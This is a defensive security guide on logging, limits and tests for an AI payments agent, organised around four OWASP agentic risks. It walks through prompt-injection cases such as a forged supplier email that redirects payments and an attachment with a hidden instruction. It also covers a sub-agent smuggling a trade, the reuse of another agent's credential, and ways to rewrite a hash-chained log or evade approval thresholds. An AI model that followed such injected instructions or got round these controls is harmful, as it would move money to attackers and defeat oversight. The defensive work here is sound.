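OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, metrics and logs. A trace follows one job through a system and consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation with named fields. The standard's semantic conventions fix those names, so that software from different vendors can record a tool's name in the same field, "gen_ai.tool.name". The conventions for generative AI have span types for starting an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool.

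OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lets each agent span carry the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier. Tool calls have a separate span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires this span to include only the operation's name, plus an error type if the call failed, and recommends adding the tool's name and a call identifier. The listed fields for a tool call do not include the agent's identifier, so an investigator has to find the agent through the surrounding trace. Sample code from Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor, avoids this by adding the agent's name and the conversation identifier to each tool span.

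By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content that matters most after an injection. They advise software not to record instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, and they make tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents opt-in too. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to different data. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* similarly documents telemetry without prompts or tool arguments, and NVIDIA's *Content Capture* advises users of the company's guardrail software to turn on content recording only when they need it.

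The conventions are also unstable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that they still had "Development" status in May 2026, after five releases that each changed them. One release replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A detection rule that used the old name would stop matching without raising an error. Release 1.42.0 then moved the conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the new location. TrueFoundry says they are still labeled Development there. Existing software should keep emitting the old version unless someone opts in to the new one, so two services in the same company can use different names for the same fact. A telemetry requirement should therefore state which version of the conventions it uses.

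The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is meant for security teams rather than developers. It gives security events a common format, so an analyst can search firewall and database records together. AWS reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. lmodel's *Class*, a rendering of the schema, shows that the profile adds two objects to events about API calls, data stores and processes. The recommended object describes the model, and the optional one covers the protocol, roles, client and session. Neither object's description mentions where a call's arguments came from.

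Neither format covers authority well. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's agent fields show developers which software ran, but auditors want to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. The company has to add fields for that information.

### One log entry for a tool call

The entry below records a refused request from the payments agent. Names that begin with "gen_ai" or "error" come from OpenTelemetry, as do the trace and span identifiers. The accounts department created the names that begin with "acct".

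| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| time | 2026-10-05T09:14:22.318Z | Orders events across systems |
| trace_id | 9f2c6b0e41d84a7795e3c08d1b6fa254 | Finds every step of the task |
| span_id | 5d07e1a93b8c42f6 | Identifies this step |
| parent_span_id | a81f3c6420be97d5 | Finds the agent run that made the call |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Separates tool calls from model calls |
| gen_ai.agent.id | payments-agent | Separates the agent from its users |
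| gen_ai.agent.version | 2026-09-28 | Shows which release ran |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | task-20417 | Links the call to the clerk's task |
| gen_ai.tool.name | issue_payment | Names the tool |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call-88213 | Matches the bank's own record |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | invoice: INV-5521; amount: 4180.00 GBP; account: A-9034 | Shows what the agent asked for |
| error.type | account_not_verified | Gives the reason for failure |
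| acct.requested_by | clerk-17 | Shows who set the task |
| acct.credential | bank-payments-only | Shows whose rights the agent used |
| acct.argument_sources | invoice: request-20417; amount: accounting system; account: mail-66102 | Traces each value to its origin |
| acct.sources_read | request-20417; mail-66102; INV-5521; note-388 | Lists the text that could have influenced the call |
| acct.inventory_version | bom-312 | Shows which tools the agent had |
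| acct.policy_version | payment-rules-41 | Lets a tester repeat the decision |
| acct.decision | deny | Records the verdict |
| acct.outcome | payment service confirms no transfer | Records whether the verdict took effect |
| acct.chain_hash | e07b4c19… (shortened) | Exposes later changes to the entry |

Suppose the log lacked the two source fields. On Monday a supplier changes banks, and a clerk checks the new account by telephone and types it into the task. On Tuesday the same account number reaches the agent in a forged email. The tool, arguments, agent and credential are the same on both days, so the two entries differ only in their times and identifiers. Any rule that works from such entries has to flag both requests or neither, because the entries don't record where the account number came from.

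The model cannot be relied on to report that origin, so the host has to work it out. The host can search the texts the agent has loaded for each argument's value. This fails if the model rewrites the value, for instance by converting a currency, or if an email changes the agent's choice without supplying any value. A hijacked agent that obeys an emailed instruction to "pay this invoice first" takes the invoice, amount and account from the accounting system, so every argument has a trusted source. The email then appears only in the list of texts the agent read. An investigator can start with that list, though it will usually include innocent messages too.

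The decision and the outcome need separate fields because one program makes the decision and another carries it out. In *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, Abak (2026) warns that a record of a stop instruction does not establish that every enforcement point received or applied it. A missing acknowledgement also does not prove that the instruction failed to arrive. In the accounts department, the policy engine should therefore write the decision and the payment service should write the outcome.

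### Protecting the log against changes

An intruder who can alter the log can remove the evidence. Hash chains make such changes detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the i-th entry without its own hash, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, an auditor who recomputes the hashes from that entry onward will find that those for entries 40 through 100 no longer match.

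An intruder who controls the whole log can get around the chain by changing entry 40 and recomputing the 61 hashes from there to the end. Deleting the last five entries is even easier, since the remaining 95 still form a valid chain. To detect such changes, the auditor needs a recent hash from somewhere the intruder cannot reach. One individual proposal to the IETF, for signed receipts of agent actions, requires at least one outside timestamp for this purpose. If the accounts department sends its latest hash to an outside service every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

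Even a perfect hash chain protects only the entries the software wrote. It cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded or detect an entry that was false when written. If the host wrongly attributes the account number to the clerk, the hash check will still pass as long as nobody alters the entry.

### Collecting records at the endpoint or at a gateway

An endpoint collector runs on the same machine as the agent, often inside the agent's own software. Honeycomb's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can send OpenTelemetry data itself and fills in many of the standard fields. A gateway is a separate server that the agent's traffic passes through on its way to models or tools.

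A collector on the endpoint can record more, including which file the agent opened, which command it ran and which note it loaded, even when nothing crosses the network. But it has to work with every framework the company uses, and OpenTelemetry's guidance is for developers to add records by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. An agent with permission to run commands might also be able to switch the collector off, which is the isolation problem from Schneider's conditions.

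The gateway is easier to isolate, and one installation can cover many agents, but it misses local commands and any connection that bypasses it. The data it can record also depends on the traffic it carries. A gateway for tool calls receives the account number but not information about where it came from. A gateway for model calls receives the full text sent to the model, including the supplier's email, but may not record whether the payment went through.

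For the payments agent, the company should record the origin of each call at the endpoint and its outcome at the payment service, with the call identifier in both records. Every transfer passes through the payment service, so it works as a gateway for the action that matters most. Schneider gives a reason to enforce a rule there as well: when a single component handles all the events a rule concerns, the company has to trust only that component. The company can also check the two sets of records against each other. If a payment has no matching entry from the agent, either the endpoint collector has failed or someone has used the bank credential outside the agent, and both cases deserve an alert.

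Some rules cannot be enforced at a single point. For example, "No external message after reading confidential data" involves both the document store and the mail system, so the monitor's state has to be shared between them. If the company cannot do that, it can have one agent read the data and another send the messages, and check what passes between the agents.

### Privacy, volume and retention

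Recording everything the agent reads would make it possible to answer most questions about origins, but it would take a lot of storage. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step, so if each step adds k kilobytes, a log that stores the full input each time holds k × n(n + 1)/2 kilobytes for a task of n steps. With 10 kilobytes a step and 20 steps, that is 2,100 kilobytes per task, compared with 200 if the log stores each piece of text once. At 500 tasks a day, the two approaches would produce about 383 and 37 gigabytes a year, respectively.

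For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only references in the trace. The separate store can have stricter access rules, so a developer can investigate a slow payment without reading suppliers' letters. The conventions also permit truncating long messages, which costs less but may remove the instruction that redirected the agent. Sampling, in which the software keeps only a fraction of traces, is reasonable for studying speed but poorly suited to investigating fraud, because the relevant trace will probably be gone.

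Content records are themselves a security risk, because a store of every email, invoice and bank detail the agent has read is an attractive target for attackers. The store also documents the clerks' working day. The company should collect only what an investigator would use, exclude passwords and other credentials, and log who reads the store. These measures take staff time and money.

The retention period should cover the delay between a cause and its discovery. A false note in the payments agent's store can affect its payments for 30 days before the note expires. If the company reconciles its accounts with suppliers every quarter, another 90 days or so may pass before anyone notices a duplicate payment. The company therefore needs to keep the emails behind the notes available for at least 120 days, plus time for the investigation. Entries without content are smaller and less sensitive,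 so the company can keep them for a year.

Deleting a letter from an entry in the hash chain makes every later hash fail. If the entry holds a hash of the letter and the letter itself is stored elsewhere, staff can delete the letter on schedule without breaking the chain. Anyone with the log could still recover a short value, such as an account number, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. To prevent this, the logging software should add a secret random value before hashing, and staff should delete that value along with the content.

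## Four risks worked through to settings and telemetry

The four mappings below assume that an attacker has already fooled the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes the same assumption in a security design for agents that manage computer clusters. The design assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control over the agent's choice of tools and arguments. A setting that depends on the model's judgement would then offer no protection, so each setting here belongs in the host, the payment service or the service that issues credentials. All amounts, times and limits are illustrative, and a company would choose its own from its payment history.

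### Goal hijack (ASI01)

The loss to prevent is a payment to an attacker's bank account. One chain of events that leads to it is:

1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week.
2. The agent reads an email, apparently from a supplier, that gives new bank details and demands the balance at once.
3. The agent requests a payment to the new account.
4. The payment service sends the money.

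The team blocks event 3 with these settings:

```
# Illustrative values
task:
  invoices: due by 9 October 2026, at most 12, from accounting system
  lock: before the agent opens any email
emails, attachments, tool results:
  label: untrusted
  may change the task: no
issue_payment:
  invoice: must be on the task's list
  amount: must equal the accounting system's amount
  account: must equal the supplier register's account
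  if the account differs: refuse, and ask the finance manager
  if any argument is missing: refuse
```

The host builds the list of invoices from the accounting system before the agent opens any mail. If an email then leads the agent to try to pay an invoice that is not on the list, the payment service refuses. Tallam cites a more thorough defence called CaMeL, which works out the flow of commands and data from the user's trusted request.

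The label "untrusted" has no effect unless software acts on it, so the host uses it here to stop outside text from changing the task. One of LatticeFlow AI's automated checks tests only whether the agents' standing instructions tell them to treat inputs as untrusted, so an agent could pass it and still pay a forged account.

The account check also needs a structured request. In O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a fixed check inspects the vendor and the amount in an invoice agent's tool call. If the agent instead wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another language model would have to interpret the sentence, and an attacker might fool that model too.

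Refusing every new account would also block suppliers who really have changed banks. The finance manager therefore phones the supplier, using the number in the register rather than the one in the email. If the change is genuine, the manager updates the register and the agent resubmits the payment, so the payment service needs no exception to its rule.

*When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) proposes a stricter design, in which a model exposed to untrusted data can neither read nor write sensitive resources. The payments agent breaks this rule because it reads suppliers' mail and moves money. To comply, the company could have a second model, with no payment tool, read the mail and pass on only an invoice number for the host to look up. The agent would be less able to deal with unusual mail, but the mail's text would no longer reach the model that makes payments.

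The log again needs the source of every argument. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the path by which authority reached an agent from the path by which content reached it, and argue that the authorisation decision should consider both. For this risk, the payment service and host together record:

- the locked list of invoices and the time of the lock
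- the invoice, amount and account requested, with the source of each
- the account in the supplier register at that moment
- the decision, and any later change to the register with the name of the person who made it

The detection rule raises an alert when the requested account came from an email or attachment and doesn't match the one in the register. Suppliers print their bank details on most bills, so a rule without the register check would raise alerts constantly.

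For the test, the team plants the forged email in a copy of the system with a dummy bank. The payment service should refuse the payment, notify the finance manager and raise the alert. When the team turns off the account check, the payment should go through. The team also sends the bad request directly to the payment service.

A hijacked agent can still choose the order in which it pays the listed invoices, which could favour one supplier when cash is short. The settings also rely on the supplier register. An impostor who answers the supplier's telephone, or an intruder who can edit the register, would defeat the account check.

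### Approval fatigue

The finance manager's approval is useful only if the manager has the time and information to refuse. If the agent handles 500 tasks a day and one in ten needs approval, the manager gets 50 requests, which take two and a half hours at three minutes each. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the manager sees a fraud about once every 20 working days, and few people would still be reading as carefully after approving 999 harmless requests.

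If only bank account changes need approval, the manager might get two requests a day. Assuming that the same frauds all involve a changed account, one request in 40 is now fraudulent, and the manager has time to call the supplier about each one. The manager would no longer have a chance to spot other kinds of fraud, so fixed limits have to cover those.

LatticeFlow AI's controls for Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) call for plain-language risk summaries that the model has not written. Otherwise, a hijacked agent would write the justification for its own payment, perhaps with a convincing story about the supplier's merger. The payment approval screen should instead show the old account, the new account, the message that supplied the new account details and the telephone number on file, all taken directly from the company's records. These controls are professional recommendations, so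 they don't establish how many bad payments a tired manager would still approve.

An attacker can also try to avoid or exhaust the approver. Microsoft (2026) added a failure mode called "Capability / Architecture Disclosure" to its taxonomy after a year of red teaming (authorised attack testing). An agent may disclose, among other details, the logic that triggers human approval. If a supplier's email can get the agent to reveal that only payments above £5,000 go to a person, an attacker can avoid review by sending a false bill for £4,900. The company should therefore choose limits that still work when the attacker knows them.

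Someone could also send dozens of false bank changes to hide one that matters. Grouping requests by supplier would help, and an unanswered request should remain refused however long the queue gets. SecureFlag recommends watching for "governance drift", in which approvals increase and checks decrease over time. To detect this, the company can log when the manager opened and decided each request, and whether there was a telephone call. A month of approvals within ten seconds would be a reason to narrow the trigger or add staff.

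### Tool misuse (ASI02)

The second loss comes from payments that are all individually permitted. A dishonest supplier with a verified account sends bills for goods that nobody ordered:

1. The supplier emails 40 bills a day for £450 each.
2. The accounting system imports them as invoices due.
3. The invoice checker passes each one, because none is a duplicate or an unusual amount.
4. The agent requests the payments over several tasks.
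5. The payment service sends £18,000 a day to a genuine, verified account.

Velida, in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's advice to give each tool a profile with its scope, maximum rate and permitted network destinations. For the payments agent's four tools, the profiles could be:

```
# Illustrative values
read_mailbox:    supplier bills only; 100 messages per task; no sending
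look_up_invoice: read only; 50 records per task
delegate_check:  the two checking agents only; 24 calls per task
issue_payment:
  destination: verified accounts only
  amount: at most 5,000 GBP
  rate: at most 100 per hour
  total for this supplier: at most 9,000 GBP in any 7 days
  total for all suppliers: at most 400,000 GBP in any 24 hours
  totals include: sent and pending payments
  at any limit: refuse and alert
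```

Without the two totals, the other payment limits would still allow 100 × £5,000, or £500,000 an hour. The false bills are far below both limits, and they add up to £90,000 in a five-day week. A cumulative limit adds the new payment to the earlier ones before the payment service decides:

a + S ≤ L

Here, a is the amount requested, S is the total sent or pending for that supplier in the past seven days, and L is the supplier's limit. With L at £9,000, the first 20 bills go through and the service refuses the 21st. The company loses £9,000 that week instead of £90,000.

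Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named such limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in agent authorisation, along with enforcement at runtime. Standard policy engines don't keep a running total, so other software has to keep one.

The payment service should keep that total itself. A counter for each task would not be enough, since the supplier's 40 bills can be spread over four tasks of ten. The service also has to reserve the money before sending it. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both read a total of £8,550, each add £450, and take the real total to £9,450. A rolling seven-day window prevents a supplier from collecting £9,000 late on Sunday and £9,000 more just after midnight, which a limit that reset every Monday would allow.

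Velida's own project, a chat agent that queries its owner's health data, shows how a limit can work inside a tool. The agent has 12 read-only tools, and those that search by date accept a range of at most 365 days. Velida states this limit in the tool's description, which makes the model less likely to exceed it, and also enforces it in code in case the model exceeds it anyway. Some tools silently reduce a request for too many records to 50. This is sensible when reading data, but a payment tool should refuse an excessive amount. If it silently cut an £8,000 payment to £5,000, the supplier would be underpaid and the accounts would be wrong.

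Velida also lists what the project lacks, including a cap on tool calls per conversation (20, for example). The software stores recent results, so repeated identical calls use few resources, but an attacker can get around this by changing the parameters each time. The project logs tool names but not arguments, partly because the arguments may contain health information. A payment log designed this way would show 20 calls to "issue_payment" but no amounts or recipients.

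The payment service therefore has to record the supplier, account, amount, invoice and purchase order for every request, plus the running totals before and after the decision and the limits in force. An investigator can then tell whether the service miscounted or the limit was too high.

The detection rule raises an alert when a supplier receives more than three times its usual weekly number of payments in seven days. If this supplier normally sends two bills a week, the alert fires at the seventh payment, when payments total £3,150. The limit alone would not stop payments until they totalled £9,000.

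To test the limit, the team submits 21 valid payments of £450 to one supplier, spread across three tasks. The payment service should send 20 and refuse the last. The team then resets the total to £8,550 and sends two requests at once, of which only one should succeed. With the cumulative limit off, every payment in both tests should go through.

A patient fraudster can stay within every limit. Six false bills of £1,500 each week come to exactly £9,000 and do not trigger the alert, so the supplier could collect £117,000 in a 13-week quarter. A cumulative limit caps how fast money is lost, but the total keeps growing until someone finds the fraud. Matching each bill to a purchase order and a delivery record would catch this fraud, unless the supplier has an accomplice in the warehouse.

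### Privilege abuse (ASI03)

The third chain begins when the payments agent shares more authority than a job needs:

1. The payments agent asks the invoice checker to review a bill and includes its bank credential in the message.
2. The invoice checker saves the credential in its memory.
3. In a later task, the invoice checker reads an attachment with a hidden instruction to settle a bill.
4. The invoice checker calls the payment service with the saved credential.
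5. The payment service recognises the credential and sends the money.

A training example from Snyk, a security company, combines the same two weaknesses. An agent called OpsBot stores credentials after an infrastructure job and does not clear them. Later, a user reaches OpsBot through another agent, DataVizBot, and OpsBot accepts the request because it came from an agent. SANS, which trains security staff, says company agents may be the most dangerous confused deputies in a cloud environment.

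To prevent this, the payment service can calculate the agent's effective rights for each call:

R = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the user's set of rights, A is the agent's and T is the task's. The symbol ∩ means that R contains only the rights found in all three. Suppose the clerk may pay any supplier invoice and edit the supplier register, the agent may pay supplier invoices and staff expenses, and the task covers 12 listed invoices. The agent can then pay only those 12 invoices. It cannot use the clerk's authority to edit the register, or its own authority to pay the clerk's expenses.

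When the payments agent delegates work, the same calculation continues down the chain:

R(child) = R(parent) ∩ A(child) ∩ D

D is the set of rights that the parent passes on. The invoice checker's own rights, A(child), include reading invoices but not paying them. Even if the payments agent mistakenly passes on the right to pay, the invoice checker's effective rights do not include it. Tallam uses this kind of intersection and also drops any right that has expired. In trials, the reference software narrowed rights correctly every time. This supports the calculation, but Tallam leaves tests against attacks on live agents for later work.

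```
# Illustrative values
effective rights: intersection of user, agent and task
credential:
  issued: at the tool call, for one task and one agent
  lifetime: 10 minutes
  placed in text the model reads: never
delegation:
  child's scope: must be a subset of the parent's scope
  check: when issuing the credential and again at each use
  otherwise: refuse and alert
```

Podala Narasimha explains how to use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange to put two identities in one credential. OAuth is a common standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. A gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool's server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. The server has to check both sets of permissions itself, because if it checks only the agent's, the agent's full rights apply again.

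Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential can be used, and binding it to one agent stops event 4 in the chain because the invoice checker cannot use a credential issued to the payments agent. It is safer still if the model never receives the credential, because a prompt injection then cannot make the model reveal it. In Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, the tool's software obtains a token when the call is made, and the token is limited to calendar events, so the agent does not manage the user's credentials. Brauchler likewise advises developers to keep the authorisation mechanism out of the text that the model reads and to attach the user's permissions in the backend.

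The subset check has to compare the contents of a scope as well as its name, since "payments up to £5,000" and "payments up to £500" could both be named "payments". A child's scope is a subset only if every action in it is in the parent's scope, on the same or fewer resources, with equal or lower limits and no later expiry. Even then, several valid subsets can together exceed the parent's limit. If an agent that may spend £5,000 delegates that limit to three others, each scope passes the check, but together they permit £15,000. The cumulative limit in the payment service prevents this because all the agents' spending counts towards one total.

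Rights can also change after the service has issued a credential. If the clerk leaves the accounts department at ten o'clock, a task that began five minutes earlier should lose the right to pay. LatticeFlow AI recommends rechecking permissions at each privileged step, so the settings require a check at use. No user requests a task that starts on a timer, so the company should name an owner for each such task and use the owner's rights as U. If the software leaves U out, the scheduled task has more authority than one that a clerk starts.

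Ordinary authorisation systems often reduce a delegation chain to its most recent caller, as Tallam points out. The log would then say only that the invoice checker asked for a payment. An investigator needs the whole chain, which might be:

| Step | Holder | Rights received | Granted by | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clerk-17 | Pay supplier invoices; edit supplier register | Staff directory | End of shift |
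| 2 | payments-agent | Pay the 12 invoices in task-20417 | clerk-17 | 09:24 |
| 3 | invoice-checker | Read the same 12 invoices | payments-agent | 09:19 |

Each entry also needs the identifiers of the grant and its parent, so that a program can follow the chain. The detection rule raises an alert whenever a delegated scope is not a subset of its parent's scope, even if the service refused to issue the credential. A single alert may come from a developer's mistake, but several from one agent in an hour suggest that someone is testing what the agent will accept.

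For the test, the team gives the invoice checker a credential that belongs to the payments agent and has it request a payment, which the payment service should refuse. The team also requests a child scope with a higher spending limit than its parent's, and reuses a valid credential after 11 minutes. Both attempts should fail, and the child scope request should raise the alert. When the team turns off one check at a time, the matching attempt should succeed.

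The intersection does not stop harmful actions that fall within everyone's rights. Okta describes Agent Session Smuggling, a vulnerability from November 2025 in which a sub-agent hides a stock trade in a routine response and the parent agent carries it out. If the rights of the user, the parent agent and the task all include trading, the intersection permits the trade. A record of where each argument came from is then more useful than a record of who had which rights. A false bill among the payments agent's 12 listed invoices would also pass the rights check.

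### Cascading failure (ASI08)

Snyk's *Cascading Failures* separates a cascade from a single compromised agent by its measurable fan-out, meaning the spread of the first defect to other agents, sessions or domains. Suppose that the company lets its checking agents consult further agents, for example on tax and credit:

1. The supplier register times out and returns an empty record.
2. The supplier checker cannot confirm the account and asks three other agents.
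3. Each of them finds the same empty record and asks three more.
4. The requests overload the register, and other tasks begin to fail.
5. Payments to genuine suppliers stop.

If each agent calls three others for four levels, one fault leads to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 runs. For b calls per agent and d levels, the total is:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

Automatic retries can make this much worse. Velida's software retries a failed call up to three times, for four attempts in all. In the worst case, every attempt starts its own calls before it fails, so three calls become 12 and the total over four levels rises to 22,621 runs. Retries therefore have to count as runs.

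A shared budget limits the number of runs however the agents behave. An ordinary task here has at most 12 invoices and two checks for each, so it needs one run of the payments agent and 24 checks. The company therefore sets the budget at 25:

| Level | Runs without a budget | Runs with a shared budget of 25 | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
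| 3 | 27 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 121 | 25 | |

If each level finishes before the next begins, the cascade stops partway through level 3, and 96 of the 121 runs never start. If every agent instead waits for its first call to finish before making its second, the software follows one branch to the bottom before it starts another. The cascade still stops after 25 runs, but 15 of them are at level 4, and the other two main branches never start. The budget therefore fixes the number of runs but not which agents they reach.

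All agents in the task have to draw on one counter outside their control. If each agent had its own allowance of three calls, the software would permit all 121 runs. Copying the remaining budget to each child would fail too, because three children with 24 runs each have 72 between them.

```
# Illustrative values
task budget:
  runs: 25, from one counter shared by all agents
  retries: count as runs
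  time: at most 15 minutes
circuit breaker for the supplier checker:
  open after: 5 failed calls in 60 seconds
  also open after: 6 changed accounts marked "verified" in 24 hours
  while open: hold every payment that needs the check
trace identifier:
  required on every message; refuse calls without it
stop control:
  scope: one task, one agent or all payments
  effect: refuse new runs and tool calls, revoke credentials
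```

The time limit catches a task that makes few calls but never finishes. Open Security Architecture lists a maximum execution time for each workflow alongside token budgets and call limits per session.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component after repeated failures, which gives the component time to recover. Velida's breaker opens after five failures, and later calls return an error immediately. In the accounts department, an open breaker has to hold the payment. If the agent skipped the check and paid anyway, the breaker would cause unchecked transfers whenever a slow register tripped it. Zealynx, a security firm, lists this kind of policy bypass through fallback paths among the most common forms of cascade.

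Ordinary circuit breakers count errors, so they miss wrong answers in the right format. The supplier checker could mark one changed account after another as verified without any call failing. The second condition covers this by counting results. If about two suppliers change banks on a normal day, six in 24 hours is unusual enough to stop and investigate.

The trace identifier lets an investigator follow a fault back to its origin. Arize's *What Are Cascading Failures?* describes an agent that reports a failed transfer because the account is closed. The report may be true, but the fault could have started when a lookup tool returned the wrong account and several later steps summarised or reused that value. If every agent records the same trace identifier and the run that called it, the investigator can work backwards to the lookup.

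The stop control is for faults that the automatic limits miss. In Velida's project, the owner can make every tool call fail by revoking one access key. The payments agent also needs a way to stop only some payments, because stopping all of them on payday would itself cause harm. A stop cannot recall money that has already left, so staff should then list the payments sent under the same trace.

For this risk, the log records the trace identifier, the calling run, the level, the retry number, the remaining budget, the breaker state, and the source of each value passed between agents. It also records each stop instruction and the components that confirmed it.

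The detection rule sends an alert when a task with n invoices exceeds the 1 + 2n runs it should need. For a task with three invoices, the alert fires on the eighth run, well before the budget is used up.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a test method that injects faults into multi-agent systems. Its 15 fault types include message storms, message cycles and blind trust in another agent. The accounts department can borrow the idea by building dummy agents that always call three others. The test should produce 121 runs over four levels with the budget off and 25 with it on. A second test makes the supplier checker mark six changed accounts as verified and confirms that the breaker opens. Before raising any limit, the team can also rerun recent agent actions in an isolated copy, as SecureFlag recommends, to see how far a fault would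 now spread.

The budget applies to each task separately. If 500 tasks in a day all hit the same fault, they can use 12,500 runs, so the register needs its own rate limit. Corrupted shared data is harder to contain. One wrong account in the supplier register can affect hundreds of tasks, each with a normal number of runs and no errors. The breaker on changed accounts also allows five bad changes before it opens. If each of those suppliers has a weekly payment limit of £9,000, the company could still lose £45,000.

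### The four mappings together

Several of these controls depend on the same supplier register. If an intruder edits it directly, the account check accepts the false account, and the breaker misses the edit because it counts only the supplier checker's changes. The cumulative payment limit still works because it counts all money leaving the company, whatever the reason. This limit would be a good control to build first, since it reduces the largest possible loss under all four risks, including those that begin with a mistake. The values in this table are illustrative too.

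| | Goal hijack (ASI01) | Tool misuse (ASI02) | Privilege abuse (ASI03) | Cascading failure (ASI08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to block | Payment request for an account supplied by email | Another small payment that takes the total too high | Payment request with another agent's credential | Another agent run after the task's budget is gone |
| Preventive setting | Task locked before mail is read; account must match the register | £9,000 per supplier in any 7 days, plus limits per payment and per hour | User, agent and task rights intersect; credentials last 10 minutes | 25 shared runs; circuit breaker; stop control |
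| Main log fields | Source of each argument; account on file; register changes | Supplier; amount; running totals; limits in force | Every holder in the chain, with scope, parent grant and expiry | Trace; calling run; level; budget left; breaker state |
| Alert | Account differs from the register and came from outside text | More than three times the supplier's usual weekly payments | Delegated scope is not a subset of its parent's | More than 1 + 2n runs for n invoices |
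| Test | Forged email with new bank details | 21 payments of £450 across three tasks | Borrowed credential, wider child scope, expired credential | Dummy agents that each call three others |
| Residual risk | Payment order; a false entry in the register | Slow fraud below every limit | Harm within the rights that all three share | Corrupted data that many tasks read |

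## Published mappings and what expert judgement can show

The four mappings above required detailed knowledge of one accounts department. A company that wants to address all ten OWASP entries will probably look for a published mapping to start from. Several exist, but they differ in what they connect, who made them, how they were checked and how close they come to a testable setting.

### The main mappings compared

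OWASP has published at least two crosswalks for its agentic list. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, links the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A certified company can use it to see which risks its controls address, and a team worried about one risk can find the related requirements. The crosswalk also lists eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly around agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply-chain attestation and schema controls. Engineers may find this list the most useful part, because an AIUC-1 certificate is weak evidence about a company's defences in those areas.

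OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO frameworks and the EU AI Act. With 1,275 possible pairs of vulnerability and framework, the mapping works best as an index. For example, a team audited against an ISO standard can use it to find the clauses relevant to goal hijack and then read them. OWASP's announcements of the two crosswalks do not explain how the links were checked.

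MITRE's ATLAS, one of those 25 frameworks, applies the ATT&CK approach to AI. It catalogs attackers' techniques against AI systems and links them to mitigations and case studies. For example, it links the technique LLM Prompt Injection to the mitigation Generative AI Guardrails. A team still has to decide which guardrail to use, where to run it and what it should block.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, cross-references the OWASP list in its AI governance framework. Its index includes only six of the ten entries, omitting tool misuse, privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. FINOS may address these four under its own headings, so a bank that used the index to measure coverage couldn't tell whether they lacked controls or only cross-references.

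Two companies go into more detail. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10 — Compliance Mapping* (2026) maps each risk to parts of the company's own Agent Governance Toolkit, and LatticeFlow AI breaks the risks down into controls with automated checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which are government bodies with no product to sell, also offer guidance.

| Mapping | What it joins | Basis | Closest it comes to a testable setting |
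|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP and AIUC-1 | Ten risks and a certification standard | Expert comparison | A requirement in the standard |
| OWASP industry crosswalk | 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks | Expert comparison | A control in another framework |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and mitigations | Case studies and expert judgement | A general mitigation |
| FINOS | Six of the ten risks and its own framework | No reasons given in the index | A cross-reference |
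| Microsoft | Ten risks and its own software | Its own assessment, with code samples | A policy that denies a named action |
| LatticeFlow AI | Ten risks, 41 controls and 14 checks | Its own breakdown; checks for one platform | A list of permitted network destinations |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Five risk groups and a separate list of practices | Agreement among six agencies | No write access to logs for agents |

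### From 41 controls to 14 checks

LatticeFlow AI's checks are for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. In a September 2026 copy of the framework, 18 of the 36 controls for ASI01 to ASI09 had at least one check. With Rogue Agents (ASI10) included, the count was 19 of 41.

| Risk | Controls | With a check | A control without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | 4 | 3 | Alerts on unexpected goal changes |
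| ASI02 Tool misuse | 5 | 4 | Exact tool names and versions |
| ASI03 Privilege abuse | 4 | 2 | Alerts on rights gained through delegation |
| ASI04 Supply chain | 4 | 1 | Emergency revocation of a compromised tool |
| ASI05 Code execution | 3 | 3 | None |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | 4 | 1 | Expiry of unverified memories |
| ASI07 Communication between agents | 4 | 0 | Signed messages |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | 4 | 2 | Quotas and circuit breakers |
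| ASI09 Human trust | 4 | 2 | Plain-language risk summaries |
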